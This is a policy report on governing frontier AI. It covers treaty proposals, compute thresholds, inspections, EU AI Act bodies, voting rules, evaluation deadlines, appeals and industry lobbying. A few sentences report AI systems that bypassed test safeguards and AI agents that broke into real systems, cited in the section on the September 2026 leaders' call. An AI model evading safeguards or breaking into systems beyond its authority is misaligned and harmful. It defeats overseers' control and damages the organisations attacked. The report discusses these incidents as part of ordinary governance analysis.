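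For AI, an international body could audit regulators such as the EU's AI Office or New York's DIGIT instead of developers such as OpenAI. Governments might accept this more easily because the body would need few technical secrets. But it requires a regulator to audit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating frontier models or deciding on their release, and that China also lacks a clearly empowered evaluator. The two countries that matter most would therefore fail the audit at first, or the auditors would have to lower the standard.

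### The proposed bodies

Belfield's plan for an International AI Agency also begins with regulators. The agency would grow out of the network of government institutes that test AI models. It would bring national rules closer together, monitor whether states complied with agreed safeguards, and later try out inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would promote research and share the benefits of the technology. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, states could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules. Belfield expects all this to take years or decades.

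The chip agreement would put strong pressure on most countries but little on the United States, which controls the chip supply. Its pressure on China would weaken every year as China's own chips improve.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. The treaty would require developers above a compute threshold to undergo audits of their models, security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it considered the risks unacceptable. Existential Risk Observatory's summary of the proposal, *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, states that the treaty would cover public and private models, both military and civilian, and acknowledges that it needs the United States and China.

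Scholefield and colleagues also reviewed earlier proposals and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, mostly lower than those in national laws. The lowest is half the compute that GPT-2 needed in 2019, by Belfield's figure. A single H100 running at 40% utilisation would reach it in 29 days, so inspectors would have to watch everyone who owned one. A treaty that depends on inspections needs a threshold high enough to keep the number of sites manageable.

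A power to pause also depends on how the institutes judge a model. The UK's institute says its evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe. One researcher in the review, Righetti, therefore wants tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a trial of whether non-experts could use it to make a biological weapon. Two others, Miotti and Wasil, want the developer to provide positive evidence of safety. If the tests are inconclusive, development continues under Righetti's approach but stops under theirs. Inconclusive results may be common because evaluation is still immature, so negotiators would have to choose between these approaches before they debated thresholds.

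Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the size of training runs and some kinds of research until superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) can be developed safely. Existing, safe uses of AI would continue.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each of the two states. Northmere and Calder, by contrast, each earned more by skipping the tests whatever the other did. Restraint becomes rational if racing is dangerous enough to harm the winner too. Suppose each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 4 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each state then does best by matching its rival, because holding back earns 10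 instead of 8 if the rival holds back, and racing earns 4 instead of 2 if the rival races. With these invented numbers, each state should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

Inspections could provide that confidence. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly argue that states can limit frontier development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. If they are right about the payoffs, inspectors would only have to make secret racing unlikely enough for each side to keep to the agreement, even if they missed some violations. If the winner of a race could escape most of the harm, the states would need penalties as well as inspections.

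Canada is promoting a "technology stability board". Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the board with G7 counterparts in September and said it would evaluate models before their release (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. On 3 December, Solomon told reporters that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

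The comparison with the Financial Stability Board only partly fits what Solomon described. The Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including American and Chinese ones. It agrees on standards, reviews how members apply them and names the world's most important banks, which national regulators then supervise more strictly. But it does not examine banks itself, and its charter creates no legal obligations. To test AI models, a similar board would need technical staff and access to developers' systems, neither of which the Financial Stability Board's design provides. It could start much sooner if it only coordinated regulators.

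Anthropic would begin with a smaller group of countries. At a private G7 lunch with President Trump and other leaders in June, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada supported the idea, but the lunch produced nothing binding (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Amodei's September plan starts with embedded evaluators. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects some of this to need government support for legal reasons. The United States and other democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

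| Proposal | What it would examine | Whom it would bind | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency | National rules, later data centres | States | The agency, by certifying states |
| Belfield's chip agreement | Where advanced chips go | States that trade in them | Chip exporters, following the agency's certificates |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Models, security and governance above a compute threshold | States and, through them, civilian and military developers | A network of safety institutes that could pause development |
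| Scher and colleagues | The size of training runs and some research | Members of a coalition led by the US and China | The coalition |
| Martin and Kelly | Development and deployment of frontier models | The US and China | The two governments, with independent audits |
| Canada's board | Models before release | Nobody directly, if it followed the financial model | National regulators, on the same assumption |
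| Anthropic | Companies' safety practices and pace | Developers in democracies first, rival states later | Democratic governments led by the US |

Past agreements offer some guidance on who should inspect. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 ways of checking compliance in 31 agreements. In agreements between two states, the states inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. In agreements among more states, governments inspected one another in about half of cases and otherwise relied more on international bodies. The study recommends starting with government inspections of AI labs under agreements between two countries, while preparing an international inspectorate for later.

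An international treaty can reach private companies. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, Soviet inspectors were stationed at a Utah plant owned by Hercules, an American company, and American inspectors checked every truck leaving a Soviet missile factory.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September, is a joint appeal by leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission. It cites AI systems that bypassed test safeguards and broke into real systems.

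The signatories ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reach certain capability levels.

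The call asks companies for mandatory tests, but only a government can make tests mandatory. The institution would convene states when a model crossed a threshold, but it could not stop the model. However, the signatories want the institution to cover capability, which is a better indicator of danger than compute.

The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among them, although other countries could still join. France, the UK and Japan signed the Paris Call seven weeks later, so their absence probably didn't mean that they opposed cooperation. The United States and China signed neither call.

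The signatories still have some power of their own. The EU can already fine developers or take their models off its market, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines the leading chipmakers need. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that middle powers could make access to their markets conditional on AI agents complying with agreed standards. These conditions would apply to sales in those markets but not to training abroad.

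### The United States and China

The Trump administration opposes an international regulator. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told agencies to promote American AI abroad and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. American policy has changed before. In 2024 the Biden administration led work on a UN resolution on AI, according to the forum post *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*.

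The administration is more willing to control AI on its own. The mid-2026 restriction on Claude Fable 5 was part of a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. A group led by the National Security Agency designed the voluntary scheme for testing models before release, and the White House intends to keep the framework secret, although an international body would want to see this kind of information.

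A US president who wanted a treaty would still need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed, with support from presidents of both parties. An agreement between regulators, like the one behind the Financial Stability Board, would not need a Senate vote.

China supports international oversight in principle. It endorsed a multilateral approach in the same Security Council debate, its premier proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, and Xi Jinping called for a global governance system a year later. These statements don't commit China to admitting inspectors. But China and the United States both admit OPCW inspectors to their chemical plants, so neither country objects to foreign inspection on principle.

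The terms would be harder to agree on. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A treaty that slowed both countries equally would preserve that lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept permanent second place, and that the US must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Such threats could convince China to make its own chips sooner, which would weaken the main source of American leverage.

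In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) urges Britain to use its coming presidency of the G20, which includes both powers, to seek limits that would prevent a loss of control over AI. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. The summer's break-ins led to statements and a round of diplomacy, but evidently they were not a large enough crisis to produce a treaty.

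### Military work, withdrawal and secrets

States gave up chemical weapons partly because they had other ways to fight. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and AI may not have one. The study considers an international monopoly on advanced AI as an alternative because it would need less intrusive monitoring, but states would have to give up some sovereignty to it. Lewis (2026) is even more sceptical, calling proposals for an agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality" in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*.

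An AI treaty could exempt military models, as the EU's AI Act does. More states would probably join, but a developer that sold to both armies and businesses could train a model under a defence contract and later adapt it for civilian customers. If the treaty covered military models, as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would, inspectors would have to enter highly secret buildings. As a compromise, they could count the chips at military sites without examining what the chips compute. This would limit how much a state could hide, since chips reserved for the military could not also train a declared civilian model.

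States can also refuse inspections or leave an agreement. Russia stopped allowing inspections under its nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, and the US left the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. The treaty that put Soviet inspectors in Utah ended in 2019, when the US withdrew, accusing Russia of violating it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members leave with 90 days' notice, though none has.

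Finke recommends four months' notice for a treaty that limits training compute, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. Members would then have time to respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. A state that gave notice, waited four months and then began a 154-day run, as long as Northmere's, would have a finished model about nine months after the announcement. That warning is useful as long as the state hasn't secretly started early. In Finke's scenario, members have no technical means of stopping one another, so the main consequence of breaking the treaty is a damaged reputation.

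Developers also need to know how the limits would end. None of the treaties Finke surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. For AI, Finke proposes a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out when it is safe to raise the compute limit.

Governments have often disagreed about how much inspection to allow. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Inspectors could tell a test from an earthquake, but they could also spy. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty each side could accept. The negotiators eventually left underground tests out of the treaty. Negotiators of an AI treaty could be tempted to leave out whatever is hardest to inspect, such as research inside companies.

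Trade secrets have also been an obstacle to inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and in 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections, partly because it feared for the secrets of its drug and biotechnology companies. AI developers have a stronger objection, because a thief can run a copied model at once, whereas a visitor who learns how a chemical plant works still has to build one. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company can protect itself against criminal gangs and disloyal employees. An inspectorate that held copies of models would need better security than the companies it inspected.

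Inspectors may not need copies of the models. Soviet inspectors at the Hercules plant in Utah watched what left the plant and did not have to learn how the company made its rocket motors. The sealed meters that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes would similarly let AI inspectors leave a model where it is. But AI inspectors would learn less than the Soviet inspectors did, because a missile has to leave through the gate on a truck, while a developer can send a model out as an encrypted file or use it without moving it.

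## Taking part without a vote

Regulators need developers' knowledge, but any national or international body that writes rules for frontier AI can consult developers without giving them power over the result. Governments have tried many arrangements with other industries, from excluding companies to letting them block a rule.

### From exclusion to veto

| Standing | Example | What companies can do |
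|---|---|---|
| Excluded | The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty | Nothing at its conferences |
| Consulted | Rule-making by American agencies | Comment in writing on a draft |
| Observer | International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Attend, submit papers and speak, through an association |
| Technical expert | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Let employees serve on panels that advise governments |
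| Voter | International Labour Organization (ILO) | Cast a quarter of the votes, through employers' delegates |
| Veto holder | ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names | Block policies that would bind them, if they act together |

The case for excluding an industry is that its interests can conflict so badly with the purpose of the rules that its advice does more harm than good. Members of the tobacco treaty took this view in guidelines they adopted in 2008, after cigarette companies had spent decades disputing the evidence that smoking causes cancer. Under the guidelines, officials should meet the industry only when necessary to regulate it. The policy is awkward when a state owns the company, as in China, whose delegation has included officials from its tobacco monopoly.

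The argument for excluding an industry is weaker for AI than for tobacco, because developers can make their models safer, while no company can make a safe cigarette. Officials also need developers' data to judge whether a model has become safer. Without developers, governments would have to guess how long a test takes or which records a data centre keeps.

Consultation avoids that problem with few drawbacks. An American agency usually has to publish a draft rule, accept comments from anyone and give reasons for the final version. A court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored a serious objection. But comments often arrive after the agency has chosen its approach, so they are more likely to correct details than to change the plan.

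Observers take part earlier. The IMO, the UN's shipping agency, gives more than 80 organisations consultative status as observers, including shipowners' associations and environmental groups. Each can hear what the others tell governments and reply in the same meeting, which is harder when a company talks to a minister in private. A single shipping company can't apply, so under the same rule OpenAI would have to go through an association such as the Frontier Model Forum.

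The Montreal Protocol of 1987 puts industry employees on its technical panels, beside academics and officials. They serve in a personal capacity and disclose their interests. When countries asked to let farmers keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, a technical committee judged whether the farmers had alternatives and recommended an amount, and the member states then decided. The arrangement worked partly because some companies made the substitutes and stood to gain from a fast phase-out, so industry experts did not all want the same thing.

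AI developers all profit from releasing models, though they disagree about regulation. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a government evaluator with no power to stop a release, and eight days later Anthropic proposed ways for a government to stop releases. A panel that heard from only one company would misjudge what the industry could accept.

### Should companies vote?

Employers have voted at the International Labour Organization since 1919. Each country sends four delegates, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers, and each delegate votes separately. A new labour convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. Supporters argue that employers are more likely to follow rules they helped to make, and that they can tell governments which rules a workplace can't carry out.

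Developers could make both arguments, but an AI body would find two features of the ILO hard to copy. The first is that an employers' delegate speaks for thousands of businesses, whereas three frontier developers would be voting on rules that apply mainly to them. The second is that the workers' delegate has an equal vote, which balances the employers' vote. No obvious group could do the same for AI, because the people at risk from a stolen model or an engineered virus include almost everyone and belong to no common organisation.

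Another objection to giving developers a vote is that they would lack legitimacy. Voters in a democracy can remove a government that agrees to a bad rule, but not a company's board. A developer might reply that some governments answer to nobody, and that it has more users than many countries have people. But those users didn't choose it to represent them and may know nothing about how it would vote.

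The best argument for letting companies vote is that there may be no working system without their cooperation. That argument holds for ICANN, a private non-profit organisation in California, because its power over the companies that manage and sell domain names comes from contracts with them. Those companies hold six of the seven votes in one of the two houses of the council that develops domain-name policy, and a new policy that binds them needs a majority in both. An AI scheme that rested only on promises, like the Paris Call, would need the same kind of consent, but a government with a law it can enforce would not.

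### Who advises and who decides in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, companies, independent experts and governments advise through separate bodies, and the Commission makes decisions about general-purpose models.

| Body | Members | Main power over general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory Forum | 174 people from industry, civil society and academia | Give opinions when the Board or Commission asks |
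| Scientific Panel | 60 independent experts | Warn the AI Office about a dangerous model |
| AI Board | One representative of each of the 27 member states | Advise the Commission |
| Commission, through the AI Office | EU officials | Demand information, evaluate models, restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines |

Developers and other businesses have a place in the Advisory Forum. Under the European Commission's *Article 67*, the Commission appoints the Forum's members and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The Forum writes opinions at the request of the Board or the Commission, so it has no express right to issue one unasked. But the Commission must consult it before requesting technical standards or drafting its own specifications, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). The Board can invite Forum representatives to its sub-groups, but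 only as observers.

ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) objects that only 36 of the 174 members represent registered non-profit organisations, and asks whether the Forum will become another way for AI businesses to lobby. The other 138 members are not necessarily all companies, since the Forum also includes academics. Uuk reports that in November the members elected a deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as co-chair for non-commercial interests and an executive of the Portuguese AI company Starkdata as co-chair for commercial ones.

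The Forum's late start shows that civil society loses most when there is no formal place to be heard. Applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission did not appoint the members until June 2026. Meanwhile, it was preparing amendments to the AI Act. EDRi complained in *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) that discussion of them had been limited to "Reality Checks" with a small group, mostly from industry.

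Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice still have a second channel. They have set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to discuss how to apply the code consistently (European Commission, page on the code). Through it, they meet regularly with the office that supervises them.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) does not allow members of the Scientific Panel to work for an AI provider or to have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Deciding which contracts could do so requires judgement. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the 60 experts the Commission lists, co-founded Apollo, which is assessing OpenAI's models under an agreement. The agreement is with Apollo rather than with Hobbhahn personally, and the Commission has to consider possible conflicts when it assigns the panel's work. Stricter rules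 would have made qualified people even harder to find, as they do for auditors.

The panel can act without waiting for a request. If a simple majority of its members (31 of 60) suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The office has two weeks to decide whether to act or close the alert. A request for a developer's documents needs the support of a third of the members, and the AI Office can refuse it as unnecessary or disproportionate after weighing the developer's trade secrets. The panel can also hold public-interest hearings with companies and others, and must publish who took part and what it concluded.

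Even the governments on the Board only advise. Under the European Commission's *Article 65*, they vote on matters such as the Board's procedures, and the AI Office attends without a vote. But the Commission has "exclusive powers" to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The AI Office must inform the Board before acting on an alert but doesn't need its permission. Member states have more say over general rules, because they vote on the Commission's implementing measures in a separate committee.

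A developer can influence the outcome of its own case but has no veto. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before asking it to change or withdraw a model. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can either make the offer binding and close the matter or reject the offer.

In practice, that freedom depends on having enough people to pursue the case if talks fail. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit responsible for the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation that the EU should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An understaffed office may accept a vague promise because it doesn't have the people for a long investigation, and Christoph warns that developers would realise this.

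### Seven states and three developers

Suppose an international AI body gives one vote to each of its seven member states and one to each of three developers. The number of "no" votes needed to block a rule equals the total number of votes minus the number needed to pass it, plus one. The table shows what the developers could do under different voting rules if they voted together.

| Votes needed to pass a rule | "No" votes that block it | States the developers need to block it | States the developers need to pass it |
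|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 3 | None | 5 |
| 7 of 10 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 of 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Consensus of all ten | 1 | None; each developer can block alone | 7 |
| 5 of 7, with only states voting | 3 | Developers have no votes | Developers have no votes |

If a rule needs eight votes, the seven states can agree unanimously and still fail to pass it. Lowering the requirement to six makes blocking harder, but the developers and three states could then pass a rule that the other four states oppose. They might adopt a weak international standard this way and then ask governments to drop their stricter national laws.

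Counting the 128 ways the seven states can vote yes or no gives a sense of how large this effect can be. If a rule needs six votes, the developers decide the result whenever three, four or five states are in favour, because the rule passes with their support and fails without it. That is true of 91 combinations, or 71%. The share falls to 49% if the rule needs seven votes and 23% if it needs eight. Real governments don't vote at random, and developers don't always agree with one another. Even so, a higher threshold makes it easier for companies to stop rules and harder for them to help pass their own.

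The number of developers matters too. Suppose passing a rule takes two-thirds of the votes and two more developers join. Before they joined, a rule needed seven votes out of ten, and the three developers needed one state to join them in blocking it. Now it needs eight out of twelve, and the five developers can block it alone. Companies might also split off subsidiaries to gain seats. The ILO avoids this by giving employers one of each country's four delegates, however many businesses the country has.

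Consensus gives the most power to whoever objects most. In 2012, employers' representatives on the ILO committee that reviews whether countries follow labour conventions objected to how the ILO's legal experts interpreted the right to strike. For the first time, the committee failed to agree on a list of countries to examine, so it examined no individual cases that year.

If only states vote, developers cannot block a decision by themselves. But if a body of seven states decides by consensus, each state has a veto, so a developer would need to persuade only one government to block a decision. The states could prevent this by requiring five votes out of seven.

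Abstentions can also defeat a rule. In 2005 a proposed ILO convention on fishing crews won far more than the two-thirds majority it needed. But most employers' delegates abstained, which left the votes cast one short of a quorum. The ILO did not adopt the convention until 2007. A body that gives companies votes should therefore count abstentions towards its quorum.

### When a missed deadline means yes

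Taking away a company's vote doesn't help much if the procedure lets the company get the same result another way. A recent proposal for American law shows how this can happen.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluate the most capable models before public release. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, republished the text under the same title on 18 June, with critical notes by a member of its staff (Khan, 2026).

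OpenAI's proposal calls for decisions about frontier risks to go through representative government, and gives developers no vote in CAISI. But CAISI's job would be to test models and recommend changes, "not to approve or block deployments". A developer could release a model that CAISI considered dangerous, as long as it published the findings and explained its response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline because of a lack of staff or equipment, or "other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty.

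The missed deadline matters because the public loses the evaluation, even though the evaluator can't stop a release when it finishes on time. A developer has to publish a bad result and answer questions about it, but only once the test is finished. A developer that expects bad news would therefore benefit from a delay.

OpenAI's proposal does include some pressure in the other direction. Federal agencies could not use frontier systems that had not passed a recognised evaluation, and developers would remain liable for severe harm. Khan accepts that publicity and liability may be enough for most risks, but argues that they are not enough for the worst ones, because a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe. The rule that lets a model go ahead automatically when the evaluator is late would also work worst when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests giving the evaluator a limited extension instead.

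Suppose CAISI can test two models at a time, each test takes 30 days, and the deadline is 60 days. If five developers submit models on the same day, CAISI finishes two by day 30 and two more by day 60. Under OpenAI's rule, the fifth developer can then release its model untested. With a 30-day extension, CAISI finishes the fifth test on day 90, which delays that developer's release by one month.

Developers have a good reason to want some deadline, since an agency that never decides can stop a product without having to justify it. The US Food and Drug Administration uses different defaults for testing and sale. A company can usually begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the agency objects. But it can't sell the drug merely because the agency has missed its target date. An unsafe drug could harm far more people once it is on sale than in an early trial, which involves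 a small group of supervised volunteers.

A legislature could similarly let silence count as permission for a minor update to an AI model or a trial with a few hundred users, but not for the release of a much more capable model. The review period should also start only when the developer has handed over everything the evaluator needs. The EU already applies such a rule to its own independent experts. The two weeks for handling an alert don't begin until the Scientific Panel has answered the AI Office's questions. Officials can reasonably ask the same of a developer.

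### Appeals and access to evidence

An appeal becomes a temporary veto if it automatically suspends the decision. Suppose a regulator orders Northmere to withdraw a model that the company already planned to replace in nine months. If an appeal takes a year and suspends the order, Northmere can sell the model for as long as it had planned, even if it loses the appeal.

In the World Trade Organization, this temporary veto has become permanent. Members can't adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending. Since December 2019, the appeals body has had too few judges to hear any case because the United States has blocked new appointments. A government that loses a case can therefore block the ruling indefinitely by appealing, as Indonesia did in 2022 after losing a case about its restrictions on nickel exports.

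EU courts follow a safer rule, under which an appeal doesn't suspend the Commission's decision unless the court orders it. An authority could reasonably agree to wait before collecting a fine, because it can pay the money back if it loses. It has much less reason to wait before restricting a model, since nobody can recall stolen copies or instructions that users have already obtained.

Anthropic (2026) sets out another approach in its June framework, as one of several options for Congress and other legislatures. The agency would have to ask a court to fine a developer or stop it from releasing more models. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could immediately impose a temporary restriction, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The developer would get a fast judicial review, and the restriction would give the public some protection until the court ruled.

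Companies can also hold up a decision by withholding evidence. A regulator that must prove a model is dangerous may need the developer's test results to do so. OpenAI's framework would have developers share measurements of how much AI is speeding up its own development and work with CAISI on methods for assessing those measurements. Khan argues that developers would then shape what counts as dangerous, even though CAISI would formally write the standard.

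Legal powers to demand documents reduce this problem. Anthropic's framework adds a useful incentive to share evidence, because an agency could act against a developer whose independent evaluator had too little time or access. A developer that withheld evidence could then lose the right to release its next model. Under OpenAI's missed-deadline rule, by contrast, withholding evidence might help a developer release its model sooner.

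To prevent officials from abusing their power, Anthropic's option could bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. The agency could still act if the developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluator found a significant danger, or if either broke the rules governing its work. The weakness is that, without a further safeguard, a developer might in effect veto intervention by choosing a lenient but qualified evaluator, even if government scientists were alarmed. Anthropic anticipates this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that officials could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

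### A hearing is not a vote

Fairness requires a government to listen to a developer before ordering it to withdraw a model, but it does not require the developer's agreement. Some developers would call it unfair to take away their vote when a rule may cost them billions of dollars, but a person on trial has no seat on the jury either, though they can see the evidence, call witnesses and appeal.

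The distinction is easiest to keep if the law separates general rules from individual decisions. When a government sets a compute threshold for everyone, developers can advise it through a consultation or a technical panel. When it applies the rule to Northmere, it should tell the company what it has allegedly done wrong, let it reply, give written reasons and allow it to go to an independent court. EU law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before the authority acts, unless the matter is too urgent.

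These rights also help the regulator, because officials make mistakes. They might confuse an old version of Northmere's model with the new one, or count the same chips twice when they estimate the model's training compute. The company is likely to notice before anyone else. If the regulator must answer the company's objections in writing, a court can later see whether the regulator corrected the mistake or ignored it.

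A legislator can check whether a hearing has turned into a veto by asking what happens if the company disagrees at every stage. Northmere might refuse to send documents, dispute the findings, reject a settlement and appeal. If any one of these steps stops the process indefinitely, Northmere has a veto, even if the law calls it a hearing. To avoid this, the authority must still be able to reach a decision and put it into effect within a few weeks.

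People outside the company need to be heard too. When the EU settles a competition case by accepting a company's commitments, it must first publish a summary and give others at least a month to comment. Article 93 of the AI Act allows a similar settlement with a developer but does not itself require publication or a comment period. Without them, a developer could negotiate its safety measures with the AI Office before the hospitals that use its model, or the companies its agents broke into, knew what it had offered.

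## How companies influence decisions they cannot veto

Even when developers have a legal right to be heard but not to vote, they can influence a rule long before the vote. They hold most of the evidence and employ most of the experts. They also spend money on elections, hire former officials, help write technical standards and sometimes threaten to keep a product out of a country. Most of this is legal, and regulators depend on some of it.

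### Information and expertise

In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on social media that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, many of them far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Legislators in California, New York and Illinois had all set their thresholds at 10²⁶ without this information. Anthropic is still a frontier developer under those laws if one of its models passed the threshold, but the duties attached to each frontier model might not apply to much of what it sells. That depends partly on whether McCandlish's figure includes later fine-tuning, which the laws count.

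Anthropic also published a chart that week showing three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic sells. Outsiders learned this only because the company chose to tell them. International bodies are no better placed than state legislators. The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, wants to work with AI companies, but Sofi points out that it can't make a company in San Francisco disclose its tests for chemical weapons risks.

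Before setting a compute threshold, a legislature could require developers to report, in confidence, the training compute of every model above a much lower figure, such as 10²⁵ FLOP. It would then know which models a proposed threshold would exclude, and officials could check the reports against cloud bills.

Expertise is harder to obtain by law. A 2023 study in *Science* found that about 70% of new American PhDs in AI went to work in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Legislators therefore often have to ask the companies what is feasible, and may struggle to separate technical advice from commercial preference. In July 2024 Anthropic proposed changes to SB 1047, a Californian bill on frontier AI. The following month legislators made two kinds of change that Anthropic had requested, dropping a planned new regulator from the bill and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before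 any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew enough to prescribe safety practices, which was a fair technical point, but the changes also reduced its own legal exposure. Governor Newsom vetoed the amended bill.

The best safeguard is for governments to employ people who can check companies' advice. Britain put £100 million into the team that became its AI Security Institute, which can now test models itself. A legislature without that much money can ask a competitor and an academic the same question as the first company, then publish all three answers.

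### Lobbying and elections

OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying the US federal government in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Much larger sums are going into elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the State Assembly and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI regulation.

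The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final amounts. It also prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After technology companies lobbied against the bill, Governor Hochul negotiated lower fines and the removal of that prohibition. President Trump was also threatening states over their AI laws at the time, and nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much each pressure contributed.

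American courts don't let governments cap independent spending on elections, so disclosure is the main safeguard. Political action committees must name their donors, but some non-profit groups, including Public First Action, can generally keep theirs secret. The public knows about Anthropic's gift to Public First Action because Anthropic announced it. Governments have more control over lobbying. The European Commission bars its senior officials from meeting lobbyists who aren't on a public register, and requires them to publish the meetings they hold. A regulator could go further and publish each change that a company requested to a draft rule, with the official's reason for accepting or rejecting it.

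### Officials who join companies

Rishi Sunak set up Britain's AI Safety Institute as prime minister in 2023 and became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, fifteen months after leaving office. Elizabeth Kelly ran the American institute when it agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 to test their models before release. She left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic that year. There is no evidence that either favoured a future employer while in office. But officials who hope for such a job may avoid annoying a possible employer, and former officials may get meetings that other people can't.

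The British committee that reviewed Sunak's appointments told him not to lobby the government for two years after leaving office. The committee could not punish a breach, and the government abolished it days after it published its advice. A waiting period needs a penalty, such as a fine or the loss of a pension. It should also be short and cover only companies the official dealt with directly. A long ban would make it harder to recruit qualified officials, just as it would make it harder to recruit auditors.

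### Technical standards

European laws often state a goal and leave the details to standards bodies. A company that follows an official standard under the AI Act is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law, so whoever writes the standard largely decides what compliance means. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of the European committee drafting the AI standards. It found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society.

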